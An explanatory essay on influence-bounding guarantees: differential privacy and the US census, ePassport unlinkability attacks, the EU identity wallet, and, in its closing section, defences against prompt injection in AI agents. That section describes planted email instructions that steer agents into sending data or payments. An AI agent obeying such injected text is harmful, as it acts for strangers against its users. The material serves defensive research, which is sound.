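*Differential Privacy: A Primer for a Non-Technical Audience*, by Kobbi Nissim and colleagues, gives the example of Gertrude, a 65-year-old who is deciding whether to join a medical study. She has a $100,000 life insurance policy. The insurer puts her chance of dying within a year at 1% and charges her $1,000. The study then finds that coffee drinkers are more likely to have strokes. Gertrude drinks coffee, so the insurer raises its estimate to 2% and her premium to $2,000, even if she stayed out of the study.

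Gertrude also worries about her own test results. If they showed a 50% chance that she would die within the year, an insurer who saw them would charge her $50,000. If the researchers publish their findings with ε = 0.01, her expected premium after taking part is at most e^0.01 × $2,000, or about $2,020. Differential privacy limits the expected cost of taking part, here to about $20 a year, but not the $1,000 a year that the finding itself costs her.

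### Relatives in the same survey

Researchers have disagreed about whether differential privacy works when people's records are related. Some, including Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, wrote that it requires the records to be independent of one another. Others wrote that it assumes an attacker who already knows every record except one. The definition's inventors and several colleagues replied that it makes no such assumptions. Tschantz and colleagues set out to explain how people could disagree about what a mathematically precise definition assumes.

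In their example, Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two always have the same status and that the survey publishes a noisy count of positive results with ε = 0.1. An attacker knows everyone else's results and gives Ada a 50% chance of being positive. If only Ada's record were in doubt, the published count could raise that estimate to at most 52.5%. But because Byron's status always matches Ada's, the true count is two higher if she is positive than if she is negative, and the attacker's estimate can reach 55%.

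The effect can be much larger. Suppose fifty sailors on one ship have either all caught an infection or all escaped it. With the same noise, an attacker who knows the results of everyone except these sailors can go from 50% to 99.3% certain that a particular sailor is infected. If that sailor withdraws from the survey, the other 49 records can still make the attacker 99.3% certain, because his own record changes that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

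An attacker who knows more does not always learn more. Someone who has already seen Byron's record knows Ada's status and learns nothing new about it from the count. So a guarantee that holds against the best-informed attacker does not necessarily hold against attackers who know less.

None of this mathematics was disputed. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can infer about a record only if the records are independent or the attacker already knows all the others. Tschantz and colleagues argue that these conditions are needed for a different requirement, a limit on association, and that differential privacy limits influence without them.

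They separate Ada's status, which is a fact about her body, from her data point, which is what she submits to the survey. Changing her status could affect the count in two ways:

- Ada's status → Ada's data point → the count
- Ada's status → Byron's status → Byron's data point → the count

Each path can multiply the probability of an output by e^ε, so the total effect of Ada's status can be as large as e^(2ε). Changing Byron's status has an effect of at most e^ε, because a son's genes do not cause his mother's. Changing Ada's data point without changing her body also has an effect of at most e^ε, however many relatives she has in the survey. Medical researchers use the same measure of effect when they compare the risks in treated and untreated groups.

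The limit e^ε therefore applies when Ada decides whether to submit her data, as long as her decision doesn't change Byron's. If he joins because she does, two records enter the database and the limit is e^(2ε) again.

Tschantz and colleagues proved that differential privacy is equivalent to this limit on the effect of one data point, provided that the limit holds for every possible population. The condition is needed because a program can meet the limit in one population without being differentially private. For example, suppose a program reads two records, each of which may be 0, 1 or 2. It outputs 0 if both records are 2, and otherwise outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. In a population where nobody's record is 2, changing one record has no effect because it never produces a pair of 2s. But the program isn't differentially private, and in a population with some 2s, changing one record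 can affect the output. Requiring the limit to hold in all populations makes it a property of the program alone.

McSherry has described this as the difference between secrets about you and secrets from you. Ada can withhold her answer, and differential privacy limits the consequences of giving it. Neither she nor the survey can stop Byron's answer from being evidence about her. It is reasonable to want protection against that kind of inference, but providing it requires assumptions about the population or the attacker.

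### Epsilon in the 2020 US census

The largest test of these ideas has been the 2020 United States census. Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that lets a reader identify an individual's answers, but states need detailed counts, down to single blocks, to redraw their voting districts. The Bureau protected these counts with a differentially private method called TopDown, which adds noise and then adjusts the results to make the tables consistent.

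In June 2021 the Bureau announced that the redistricting data would have an epsilon of 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing units. This allows a factor of e^19.61, or about 328 million. Here is what various values of epsilon would allow for an outcome that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the comparison case:

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest chance allowed |
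|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.101% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.111% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.272% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 19.61 | 328 million | 100% |

At 19.61, the formula by itself gives a respondent almost no reassurance. The probability of a one-in-a-billion outcome could rise to 33%. Someone undecided between two possible values for a person's record could become practically certain which is right.

The factor of 328 million is only an upper limit on how much the census could have raised anyone's risk of harm. It applies to an attacker who knows everything else and makes perfect use of every published number. The Bureau divided its epsilon among many statistics, from national totals down to blocks, so the share for each was much smaller, and the limit is much lower for an attacker who uses only a few tables. But concluding that respondents were safe in practice requires arguments about what attackers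 know and which tables they would combine, and the guarantee was attractive because it made such arguments unnecessary.

Two details weaken the guarantee slightly. The method satisfies a relaxed definition that adds a small constant to the right-hand side of the formula, which the Bureau set at 10⁻¹⁰. The Bureau also added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress (Michigan Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). Leaving out one resident of Ohio would certainly have changed Ohio's total, so no finite epsilon covers that number. The guarantee for the other tables therefore has to use a different baseline, in which the Bureau replaces one person's record with another and every state's total stays the same.

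The noise also made the statistics less accurate. In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau’s Privacy Protection*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023) compared TopDown with swapping, the older method of exchanging some households' records between places. They found the two methods about equally accurate after TopDown's adjustments. The errors were generally no larger than other census errors, but they could be substantial for places with few people.

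### The ban on noise and the 2030 census

Under current policy, the Census Bureau will not use differential privacy in 2030. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, an order the Secretary of Commerce signed on June 4, 2026, forbids "noise infusion" in any statistical product of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The preferred method is now coarsening, which means rounding numbers or grouping people into broader categories. The bureaus may withhold numbers only as a last resort.

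Until then the Census Bureau had been considering several methods for protecting block totals. *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes ten, including rounding, swapping and synthetic data. In *An American privacy emergency*, an open protest that other leading researchers also signed, however, Dwork (2026) writes that differential privacy had been the plan for 2030.

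The order excludes differential privacy mathematically as well as by its wording. Suppose an office rounds every count to the nearest ten, so 14 becomes 10 and 15 becomes 20. If one more resident raises the count from 14 to 15, the output "20" has probability 1 with her record and 0 without it, and no multiple of 0 reaches 1. The same happens with any method that uses no randomness, unless it publishes the same thing whatever the data. If two databases give different outputs, changing one into the other record by record must change the output at some step. So no useful release without randomness satisfies differential privacy for any finite epsilon.

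A coarse table can still be hard to exploit, but the office has to check what readers can work out by combining it with others. Dwork gives an example with four businesses in one county. The towns of North Bend and South Bend each have a brewery and a bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. To protect them, the office publishes only totals that cover at least two businesses. Suppose they are:

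- Beer-related jobs in North Bend: 17
- Beer-related jobs in South Bend: 28
- Brewery jobs in the county: 32
- Bottling jobs in the county: 13
- Jobs in publicly owned beer businesses: 20

The North Bend total and the brewery total add up to 49, which counts the North Bend brewery's jobs twice and those of the two privately owned businesses once. The county has 45 beer-related jobs, of which 20 are in publicly owned businesses, so the privately owned ones have 25. Subtracting 25 from 49 leaves 24, which is twice the number of jobs at the North Bend brewery, so it employs 12 people. Further subtraction gives 5, 20 and 8 jobs for the other three businesses. Together, these coarse but accurate totals reveal how many people each business employs.

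Supporters of the order put accuracy first. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), adding noise led to concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. Critics reply that the public will get fewer statistics, weaker protection or both. John Abowd, who was the Bureau's chief scientist when it adopted differential privacy, told Michigan Public that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" in the redistricting data. The Bureau agrees that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and small groups, where the risk of disclosure is highest.

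The order does not affect the published 2020 results, but a lawsuit challenges them. A group of college Republicans in Florida argues that using differential privacy in 2020 was unconstitutional, and objects to how the Bureau estimated the number of people in shared housing such as dormitories. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, a federal court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, and dismissed a new complaint in July because they lacked standing. The plaintiffs appealed, and the Supreme Court docketed the case on August 18.

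The Bureau has not yet decided how to protect the 2030 data. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that the Bureau's leaders consider swapping a form of forbidden noise and have also ruled out rounding up or down at random. They expect to make the main decisions in 2028, after publishing a demonstration product for public comment in mid-2027.

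## Unlinkability of electronic passports

Census tables have to depend on people's answers, so the Census Bureau could only limit how much they do. An electronic passport contains a chip that communicates by radio. If a stranger could recognise the chip from its replies, she could put receivers at a few doorways and track the holder between them, even without learning his name. The secret is therefore whether two readings involved the same passport. Strangers have no need to know this, so its influence on what they can observe can in principle be zero.

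ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the standard for electronic passports, Doc 9303. Horne and Mauw (2021) point out in *Discovering ePassport Vulnerabilities using Bisimilarity* that the standard requires unlinkability, meaning that an unauthorised person must not be able to use the chip to track the passport's holder. They estimate that about 4 billion passports and identity cards follow the standard.

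### The Basic Access Control exchange

The first generation of electronic passports used a protocol called Basic Access Control, or BAC, and many documents still support it. BAC lets the chip and the reader (the machine at the border) check each other before the chip sends any personal data:

1. The holder opens the passport and the reader scans the printed data page. From details such as the passport number and expiry date, it calculates two keys, one for encryption and one for authentication. The chip has the same two keys, which never change.
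2. The reader sends a fixed radio message asking for a challenge.
3. The chip replies with a new random number, N.
4. The reader chooses a random number of its own, R, and some material for a later key. It encrypts these together with N and sends the result with an authentication code, a kind of checksum that only someone with the authentication key can calculate.
5. The chip checks the code, then decrypts the message and looks for N. If both are right, it sends back N, R and its own key material, again with encryption and a code. If either is wrong, it sends an error message.

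The two devices then combine their key material into a temporary key, which protects the personal data.

The random numbers make each session's messages look new. *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties* (Hirschi, Baelde and Delaune, 2017) describes a simpler protocol with too few of them. The reader sends a random number and the chip returns it encrypted. A stranger who always sends the same number gets the same reply from the same chip, so she can recognise the chip without decrypting anything.

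A chip's responses can also identify it. *Analysing Unlinkability and Anonymity Using the Applied Pi Calculus* (Arapinis, Chothia and colleagues, 2010) reports that French passports sent one error message when the authentication code was wrong and a different one when the code was right but the number was wrong. Somebody could record the reader's message from step 4 and later replay it to passing passports. Only the original passport would accept the code and then reject the number, so its error message would identify it. British, German, Irish and Russian passports did not have this flaw.

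### A world where nobody uses a passport twice

Removing one leak after another doesn't show that none are left. Arapinis and colleagues therefore defined unlinkability by comparing two systems. In the real system there are any number of passports, each with its own keys, and each can take part in any number of sessions. The ideal system is the same except that each passport takes part in only one session, "as if, once an ePassport is read, it is destroyed", in Horne and Mauw's words. Leaving out the readers, the two descriptions differ by a single symbol:

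    real:   ! new keys . ! passport
    ideal:  ! new keys .   passport

The exclamation mark means "any number of copies of what follows". In the ideal system no two sessions share a passport, so an attacker has no sessions to link. A protocol is unlinkable if an attacker cannot tell which of the two systems she is dealing with. She can receive, block and alter every radio message, and send her own to any chip or reader. But she cannot see the scanned page, and without the keys she cannot decrypt anything.

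Unlinkability is an influence bound of zero. The protected input is the list of which passport took part in which session. Replacing a list that has repeated passports with one that has no repeats, while keeping everything else the same, must not change anything the attacker can observe. If the bound holds, no later analysis of the radio messages can link two sessions, however many receivers the attacker owns and whatever other records she has, because all such analysis is post-processing.

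The bound still depends on a few assumptions about the environment. For example, a hotel clerk who has photocopied the data page can calculate the BAC keys and recognise the passport whenever its chip is in range. Horne and Mauw also note that the details used to calculate the keys are fairly predictable, so an attacker may be able to guess them.

Unlinkability is different from anonymity. Arapinis and colleagues give the example of a radio tag that reveals its identity when somebody permanently disables it. The tag is no longer anonymous, but nobody can link its earlier sessions to that identity.

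### The search for a proof

In 2010 Arapinis and colleagues claimed that the British version of BAC was unlinkable in this sense. According to their paper, they checked the equivalence "by hand", but Horne and Mauw write that the claim was based on a proof in ProVerif, an automatic protocol checker, and that the proof succeeded only because of a bug in the program. After ProVerif's developers fixed the bug, the proof failed, but for years nobody published either a correct proof or a counterexample.

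One reason is that the problem is hard. Hirschi and colleagues explain that no algorithm can decide in general whether two such systems are equivalent when the number of sessions is unlimited, and that tools that handle a limited number of sessions could typically manage only two or three. One such tool, APTE, ran on the British protocol for two days without finishing, and its developers listed the result as "safe?".

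In 2016 Hirschi and colleagues published a proof that BAC is unlinkable for any number of sessions. They used two conditions that together guarantee unlinkability for a large class of protocols and are simpler than a direct comparison of the two systems. First, the messages must not be related in a way that helps an outsider, as they are when a chip repeats a reply. Second, once an attacker has interfered with a session, neither device may accept the other's messages as genuine. Their software, built on ProVerif, checked both conditions automatically. But their definition of "equivalent" was weaker than the 2010 definition.

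Three years later, Filimonov, Horne and colleagues returned to the 2010 definition and the 2010 model of the British passport in *Breaking Unlinkability of the ICAO 9303 Standard for e-Passports using Bisimilarity*. They found a strategy that lets an attacker tell the real system from the ideal one, so the original claim was false. The 2016 proof is still valid because it concerns a different definition.

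Even the choice of systems to compare can change the answer. In 2018 the developers of another tool, DeepSec, compared two sessions with the same passport to two sessions with different passports, and reported an attack on BAC. The attacker sends one chip's random number to both readers. If both chips then return an error, the two sessions must involve different passports. Horne and Mauw object that this attack can only prove that two passports are different. Comparing the real system with the ideal one doesn't detect this leak, because two different passports can appear in both systems. The definition therefore prevents an attacker from learning that two sessions share a passport, but allows them to learn that the passports differ. That is reasonable for a rule against tracking, although an attacker with only a few suspects could still rule them out one by one.

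### Why the two definitions disagree

The 2016 proof used trace equivalence. Two systems are trace equivalent if any record an attacker could make of her interactions with one could also have come from the other. The 2010 definition used bisimilarity, which requires each system to match the other move by move, and the choice of matching move cannot depend on what the attacker does next.

In a game with two cups, the host hides his coins and then you lift one cup. In the real game he has two coins and may put one under each cup, while in the ideal game he has only one. Afterwards you write down which cup you lifted and whether you found a coin. Anything you could write after one game you could also write after the other, so the games are trace equivalent. But only a host with two coins can make sure that you find one whichever cup you lift. If he has one coin and you choose at random, you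 will find it half the time, and the chance that you find it ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

In the passport version, the cups are two readers and a coin is the set of keys for the passport near the attacker. In the real system both readers may hold those keys, because the holder has presented the passport at both, but in the ideal system at most one of them can. The attacker receives the chip's random number, chooses a reader to pass it to, and relays the rest of the exchange. The chip can accept either reader in the real system, whereas in the ideal system it must reject at least one of them, and which one is fixed before she chooses.

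Trace equivalence compares finished records, so a success in the ideal system can always be explained afterwards by supposing that the attacker happened to choose the right reader. Early definitions of secrecy for computer systems had a similar weakness, which Wittbold and Johnson exposed by considering a user who reacts to what he sees.

Researchers have disagreed about which definition to use. Arapinis and colleagues warned in 2010 that a system might fail the bisimilarity test because of internal differences that no outsider could observe, and that failing it does not guarantee a practical attack. Hirschi and colleagues also consider bisimilarity too strict. Horne and Mauw reply that bisimilarity depends only on what an attacker can observe and do. They also report carrying out the strategy in practice, using a modified reader and passport to re-identify a real document. So for BAC, at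 least, trace equivalence misses something an attacker can do.

### ICAO's response and the newer protocol

The researchers reported the weakness to ICAO in June 2019. ICAO answered that the personal data on the chip would stay secret, and that an attacker would learn only that "somebody recently passed through a passport check".

ICAO is right that the weakness is limited. The attacker needs a reader that still holds the passport's keys, and a reader at a busy border soon replaces them with the next traveller's. By comparison, an attacker who had recorded one message could recognise a French passport for as long as it stayed in use. ICAO is also right that the flaw does not expose the passport's data, although Biometric Update's *ICAO denies alleged privacy flaw in biometric passports* reported that it did.

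But an attacker also learns that the passport near her now is the one that was at the checkpoint, which is the kind of link the standard forbids. She may be able to make this link long after the passport was checked. Horne and Mauw found that off-the-shelf readers typically keep a passport's keys until someone loads new ones, and many documents that follow the standard are identity cards, which people use in places quieter than an airport. During a lecture, a reader that still held one passport's keys came near a different passport, and the audience could tell from the resulting error message that the passports were not the same.

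ICAO also said that the problem did not affect the current version of its standard, which recommends a newer protocol called PACE. PACE protects personal data better because the chip and the reader use a secret from the data page to agree on a strong new key for each session. Each then proves to the other that it has the key. Someone who records a session and later discovers the passport's long-term key still cannot decrypt the recording.

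None of this prevents linking, because a reader that has scanned one passport still succeeds with that passport and fails with others, and an observer can tell success from failure. In 2021 Horne and Mauw proved that PACE fails the bisimilarity test for the same reason as BAC. Hirschi and colleagues had already found a different attack on PACE, in which two readers authenticate each other. This works only if both hold the same passport's keys. Labelling each message with the type of device that sent it would stop that attack, but not the one Horne and Mauw found.

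Filimonov and colleagues proposed encrypting the error message so that an outsider cannot tell it from a successful reply, and proved that this makes BAC unlinkable even under the stronger definition. The proof covers only the exchange. After a successful exchange, the chip sends the holder's data and perhaps a gate opens, and anyone who sees either knows the exchange succeeded. Horne and Mauw prefer a key that changes every session, as with the one-time codes some payment cards display. A passport used twice would then behave like two passports used once each, so the real and ideal systems would be the same. However, countries would have to agree to accept the technology.

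### What the passport model leaves out

Both definitions cover only what the model allows the attacker to observe. The models of the British passport have a single error message and no clock. The real chips of several countries always sent the same error message, but they sent it sooner when the authentication code was wrong than when the number was wrong. An attacker with a precise timer could therefore recognise these passports in the same way as the French ones. The seL4 proof also leaves out this kind of timing channel.

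PACE has another leak of this kind. The protocol has several variants, and a chip sends a list of the ones it supports before the exchange begins. Horne and Mauw point out that in a crowd with passports from many countries, this lets an observer link sessions more reliably than by guessing. If only one passport in an airport hall supports a particular set of variants, an observer can follow its holder through the hall using the list alone.

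Even a perfectly unlinkable chip would not meet the requirement that nobody be tracked, because a face-recognition camera or a person walking behind a traveller can follow him whatever passport he carries. The protocol can meet a relative requirement, whose baseline is the same traveller carrying a new passport each time. A camera records the same face in both cases, so the bound guarantees only that reusing the passport doesn't make tracking any easier.

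### The European digital identity wallet

The European Union has written a similar requirement into law. Regulation 2024/1183 requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that stores identity data and "attestations" such as proof of age or a driving licence. Article 5a(16) sets two conditions on the wallet's technical framework.

Under point (a), neither the issuer of an attestation nor anyone else may "obtain data that allows transactions or user behaviour to be tracked, linked or correlated", unless the user explicitly agrees. Under point (b), the framework must "enable privacy preserving techniques which ensure unlikeability" where the user does not have to be identified. (The last word is a misprint for "unlinkability".)

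Taken literally, point (a) limits association, and no wallet can meet it in general. If a customer shows her date of birth and postcode to two shops, the shops can probably match the records whatever protocol the wallet uses. Point (b) is closer to an influence bound, since it concerns techniques and excludes cases where the user identifies herself anyway. But a framework could "enable" such techniques without making anyone use them.

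Partisia's *A cryptographers feedback on the European Digital Identity Framework* proposes a stricter test. Two organisations that compare what a wallet showed them should learn nothing new, not even that they dealt with the same person. This should hold even if one of them works with the issuer.

He concludes that ISO/IEC 18013-5, a technical standard for the wallet, originally written for mobile driving licences, fails this test. Under the standard, an attestation carries the issuer's digital signature, a long number that stays the same each time the user shows the attestation. Two shops can link the user's visits by comparing the numbers.

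An issuer can avoid this by supplying a batch of attestations, each with its own signature and key, which the wallet uses once and discards. This implements the ideal passport system and stops shops from linking a user's visits by comparing their records. But an issuer that keeps a list of the signatures it gave to each user can still link her visits if the shops send it the signatures they received.

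epicenter.works' *Amendments* (2024), a set of proposals from an Austrian digital rights group, asked the European Commission to adopt BBS signatures instead, citing a recommendation by "renowned cryptographers". With BBS, the wallet proves that it holds a valid signature without showing it, and each proof looks new even to the issuer. The group also wanted the Commission to make the ISO standard's optional privacy measures, such as changing keys regularly, compulsory.

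Proofs of this kind can still reveal who issued the attestation. Hirschi and colleagues analysed a related scheme and proved that its users are unlinkable as long as they all have the same issuer. If each user has a different issuer, an observer can tell them apart by the issuer's public key. A Maltese visitor to a small Finnish town may therefore be easy to recognise, however good the cryptography is.

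The law's enforcement provisions also barely cover unlinkability. The articles on technical standards, which the Commission must set, and on certification, which member states must arrange, list several paragraphs of Article 5a but not paragraph 16. Certification does cover a related rule in paragraph 5, which bars the wallet from telling issuers of attestations how people use those attestations, but this rule doesn't stop shops from comparing signatures.

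Each member state must provide a wallet within 24 months after the Commission's implementing rules take effect. One of these, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024), appeared in the Official Journal on December 4, 2024. EU rules normally take effect 20 days after publication, so the deadline falls around December 24, 2026. Banks and other companies that must verify their customers' identity online have another year before they must accept the wallet, but small firms are exempt.

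The technical rules were still changing in 2026. In April, the EU data protection supervisor (EDPS) commented on a draft revision of the wallet's standards and specifications (*Formal comments on the draft implementing regulation*, 2026). The European Commission's latest consolidated version of the 2024 rules is dated August 11, less than five months before the deadline.

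## AI agents that resist steering by untrusted text

Passports and identity wallets must keep a secret from influencing what outsiders see. An AI agent also needs protection in the other direction, because it reads text that outsiders write. An agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to call. A tool is ordinary software that does something like search a mailbox or send money. A stranger who writes an email or a web page must not be able to choose what a user's agent does.

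A language model receives the user's instructions and the text it works on as one stream of words. In a prompt injection, someone puts an instruction into an email or web page, and the model may follow it as if the user had given it.

Training can make agents less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text, but it has not ruled this out. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites tests of 13 leading models with about 272,000 attacks. The attacks succeeded at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. Even at 0.5%, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Several research groups have therefore tried to limit what untrusted text can do even if the model follows it.

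### Fixing the plan and labelling the data

The seL4 proof shows that secrets in one partition cannot influence what an observer in another sees. The same idea works for agents if untrusted text replaces the secrets and the agent's actions replace what the observer sees. The requirement is then that changing the text never changes the actions.

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two language models. A planner reads the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but has no tools and can only return values. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, both built on this design in 2025.

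CaMeL's planner turns the request into a short Python program before any untrusted text arrives. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), text that arrives later can affect which of the program's branches runs but cannot add new ones. FIDES's planner chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the planner's next choice doesn't depend on the contents.

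Each piece of data also carries labels that record whether the system trusts it and who may read it. Anything made from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both. Processing doesn't remove a label. In SPA, a later design by Girrens and Wang (2026), a summary of an untrusted email is untrusted too, even if the agent saves it and uses it the next day.

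Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. FIDES has two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the choice of action and its details come from trusted data. The second allows data to go only to people who are permitted to read it. A policy can also set different requirements for different details of an action. For a message, it can require the recipient to come from trusted data but accept untrusted text, so the agent can send a colleague a summary of a web page.

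### Sending a report to the address in Bob's email

Suppose a user writes, "Send the report to the address in Bob's email." A design of this kind could handle the request as follows:

1. The planner reads the request and writes a plan: find Bob's latest email, extract an address from it, open the report, and send the report to that address.
2. A mail tool fetches the email, and the system labels it untrusted.
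3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The system can force the answer into the form of an email address, but its label is still untrusted.
4. A file tool opens the report, whose label lists the people who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the system checks the recipient. Because the address is untrusted, the system refuses the call.

Now suppose a stranger calling himself Bob wrote the email. He cannot make the agent delete files or open a different document, because the plan contains no such step. He can choose the address, because the user asked the agent to take it from the email. The check in step 5 makes that choice useless to him, but it also stops the task when the email really is from Bob.

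A less strict policy would leave the stranger some choice. If the system accepts any permitted reader's address, he can choose which of those readers receives the report. If the system asks the user to approve the exact address, she can reject a wrong one, provided she notices it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes "typed releases", in which trusted code checks one value from an untrusted text and lets it fill one specific field. An address that appears in the company directory could then fill the recipient field but could not affect which file the agent attaches. Under any policy, the stranger can prevent the report from going out by not giving an address.

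FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list. The planner may then see the answer, because someone who controls the answer has little influence, one bit for yes or no and at most log₂ n bits for a list of n options.

This bound allows some influence, but unlike differential privacy, it doesn't limit how much more likely a consequence can become. If the agent pays a bill on "yes" and does nothing on "no", a single bit can raise the probability of payment from 0 to 1. The designer therefore has to make sure that every option on the list is acceptable, as well as limit the number of bits.

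### What the theorems cover

Costa and colleagues show that their labelled agent loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. The loop repeatedly queries a model, checks the tool call the model proposes, and runs it. The result holds for any set of tools, but only for this loop, and they treat the model as deterministic.

Explicit secrecy applies to every sequence of tool calls that the loop could make. When a sequence is run as a fixed program on two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, it must leave the same public data both times. The property doesn't cover how the agent chose the sequence, so someone who can see which tools it calls may still infer a little about the secrets. Noninterference would also cover that choice, but Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because it would essentially prevent an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects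 after reading something secret.

Explicit secrecy concerns leaks. To prevent steering, FIDES relies on the policy that consequential actions must come from trusted data.

CaMeL was published without a comparable theorem, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to track a label. They developed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that run code a language model has just written. The proof checker Lean verified the proofs, which apply to the interpreter that runs the agents.

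Their theorem has to allow for two complications. Language models choose their words partly at random, so it compares probability distributions. A run may also produce no result, for example because a policy check stops it. Take two inputs that differ only in untrusted text, and let μ and ν be the distributions of the trusted results. If a run on the first input produces no result 2% of the time, the probabilities in μ add up to 98%. The theorem guarantees that a third distribution ω exists, with a total of at most 100%, such that for every result x

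μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x)

If every run produces a result, μ and ν both add up to 100%, so both equal ω and the text has no influence on the trusted results. If runs fail 2% of the time on one input and 4% on the other, the probability of any trusted outcome can differ by at most 4 percentage points, the larger of the two failure rates. Untrusted text can therefore change what the agent does with trusted data only by affecting whether the agent finishes.

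Some tasks are impossible under this rule, so LLMbda lets a program "endorse" an untrusted value (relabel it as trusted). Whoever wrote that value may then influence the agent's actions. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot expose secrets. Each endorsement also appears explicitly in the program, where an auditor can find it.

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually measure the cost of these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites a result of 77% of tasks completed for CaMeL, against 84% for an undefended agent. Other tests have found a larger cost. The table compares each system with its policy checks off and on, when nobody is attacking it:

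| System | Tasks | Language model | Checks off | Checks on | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Banking | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Banking | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
| SPA | All four areas | GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% | 29.0% | Girrens and Wang |

With the checks on, no attack in these tests succeeded. For FIDES, this result excludes three attacks that the researchers discounted because the benchmark had misjudged them. A GPT-4o agent with no defence completed 98.8% of the banking tasks. Its score fell to 37.5% when Costa and colleagues added policy checks, and hiding untrusted data in variables recovered some of the loss.

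Much of the protection comes from separating the planner from untrusted text. Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, and found that in 97 of them the attack needed a step that the plan for the user's task would never contain. In Girrens and Wang's test, fixing the plan without checking labels let through only 4 of 949 attacks. Adding the checks stopped those four as well, but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. These figures may understate the benefit of the checks, because the benchmark contains only attacks that somebody has already written, whereas the theorems cover any text.

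A better language model can recover only part of the lost performance. Using OpenAI's o1 instead of GPT-4o, FIDES made fewer mistakes with its variables and, with the checks off, performed within 6.3% of a plain agent. But many tasks require an agent to act on outside information, such as paying a bill that arrived as a file. A strict policy forbids this however capable the model is. With the checks on, SPA rejected about 53% of its plans, typically because they would have passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data.

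Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, avoids this by endorsing some values when it writes its plan. With GPT-5.2 and the checks on, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, but the test was small, so the true figure could be 19 points higher or lower. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file the attacker had written, and the agent did so. Labels record a bill's source, so they cannot show whether the user owes the money.

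### Comparison with an agent that never obeys strangers

If untrusted text had no influence on anything an agent produced, the agent's summary of an email would be the same whatever the email said, and therefore useless. FIDES and CaMeL avoid this by restricting the text's influence on only certain outputs, such as the recipient of a message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead changes the comparison case.

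In one of Dongol's examples, Alice tells her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The agent would violate noninterference by following her instruction, because noninterference requires that nothing a stranger receives depends on Alice's data. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor (the software that allows or refuses each tool call), but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it lets a stranger distinguish two possible values of Alice's data only when the stranger could also distinguish them using the reference agent, perhaps by sending a different message.

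Suppose a stranger's email contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. The stranger learns only what he could have learned by asking for a meeting, so the agent passes. If an instruction makes the agent send a password reset code as well, the agent fails, because no email would make the reference agent do that. The plan already determines what the agent may reveal, so nobody has to write a separate list.

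This definition can be too permissive. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess a four-digit PIN once and tells him whether he is right. For any two PINs, some guess would tell them apart, so an agent would pass even if an injection made it reveal the whole PIN. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter, "uniform" version, in which a rule fixed in advance decides which messages the reference agent receives, whatever the secret is. With the guess fixed, the reference agent answers "no" for 9,999 of the 10,000 PINs. The agent that reveals the PIN distinguishes all 10,000, so it fails.

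Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence". When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and never gives these tools back. Every plan is then relatively secure, even in the uniform sense. The proof matches the two agents step by step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it and nothing changes, so the reference agent simply waits. All other steps are the same for both. The proof checker Isabelle verified the theorem, which has several conditions:

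- Each injected instruction leads to a single tool call, not a whole program.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model also cannot keep obeying for ever.
- The stranger sees the content and order of the messages he receives, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals. The comparison also ignores differences in the number of messages.
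- All tool calls and all untrusted text pass through the monitor, and the stranger cannot change the plan.

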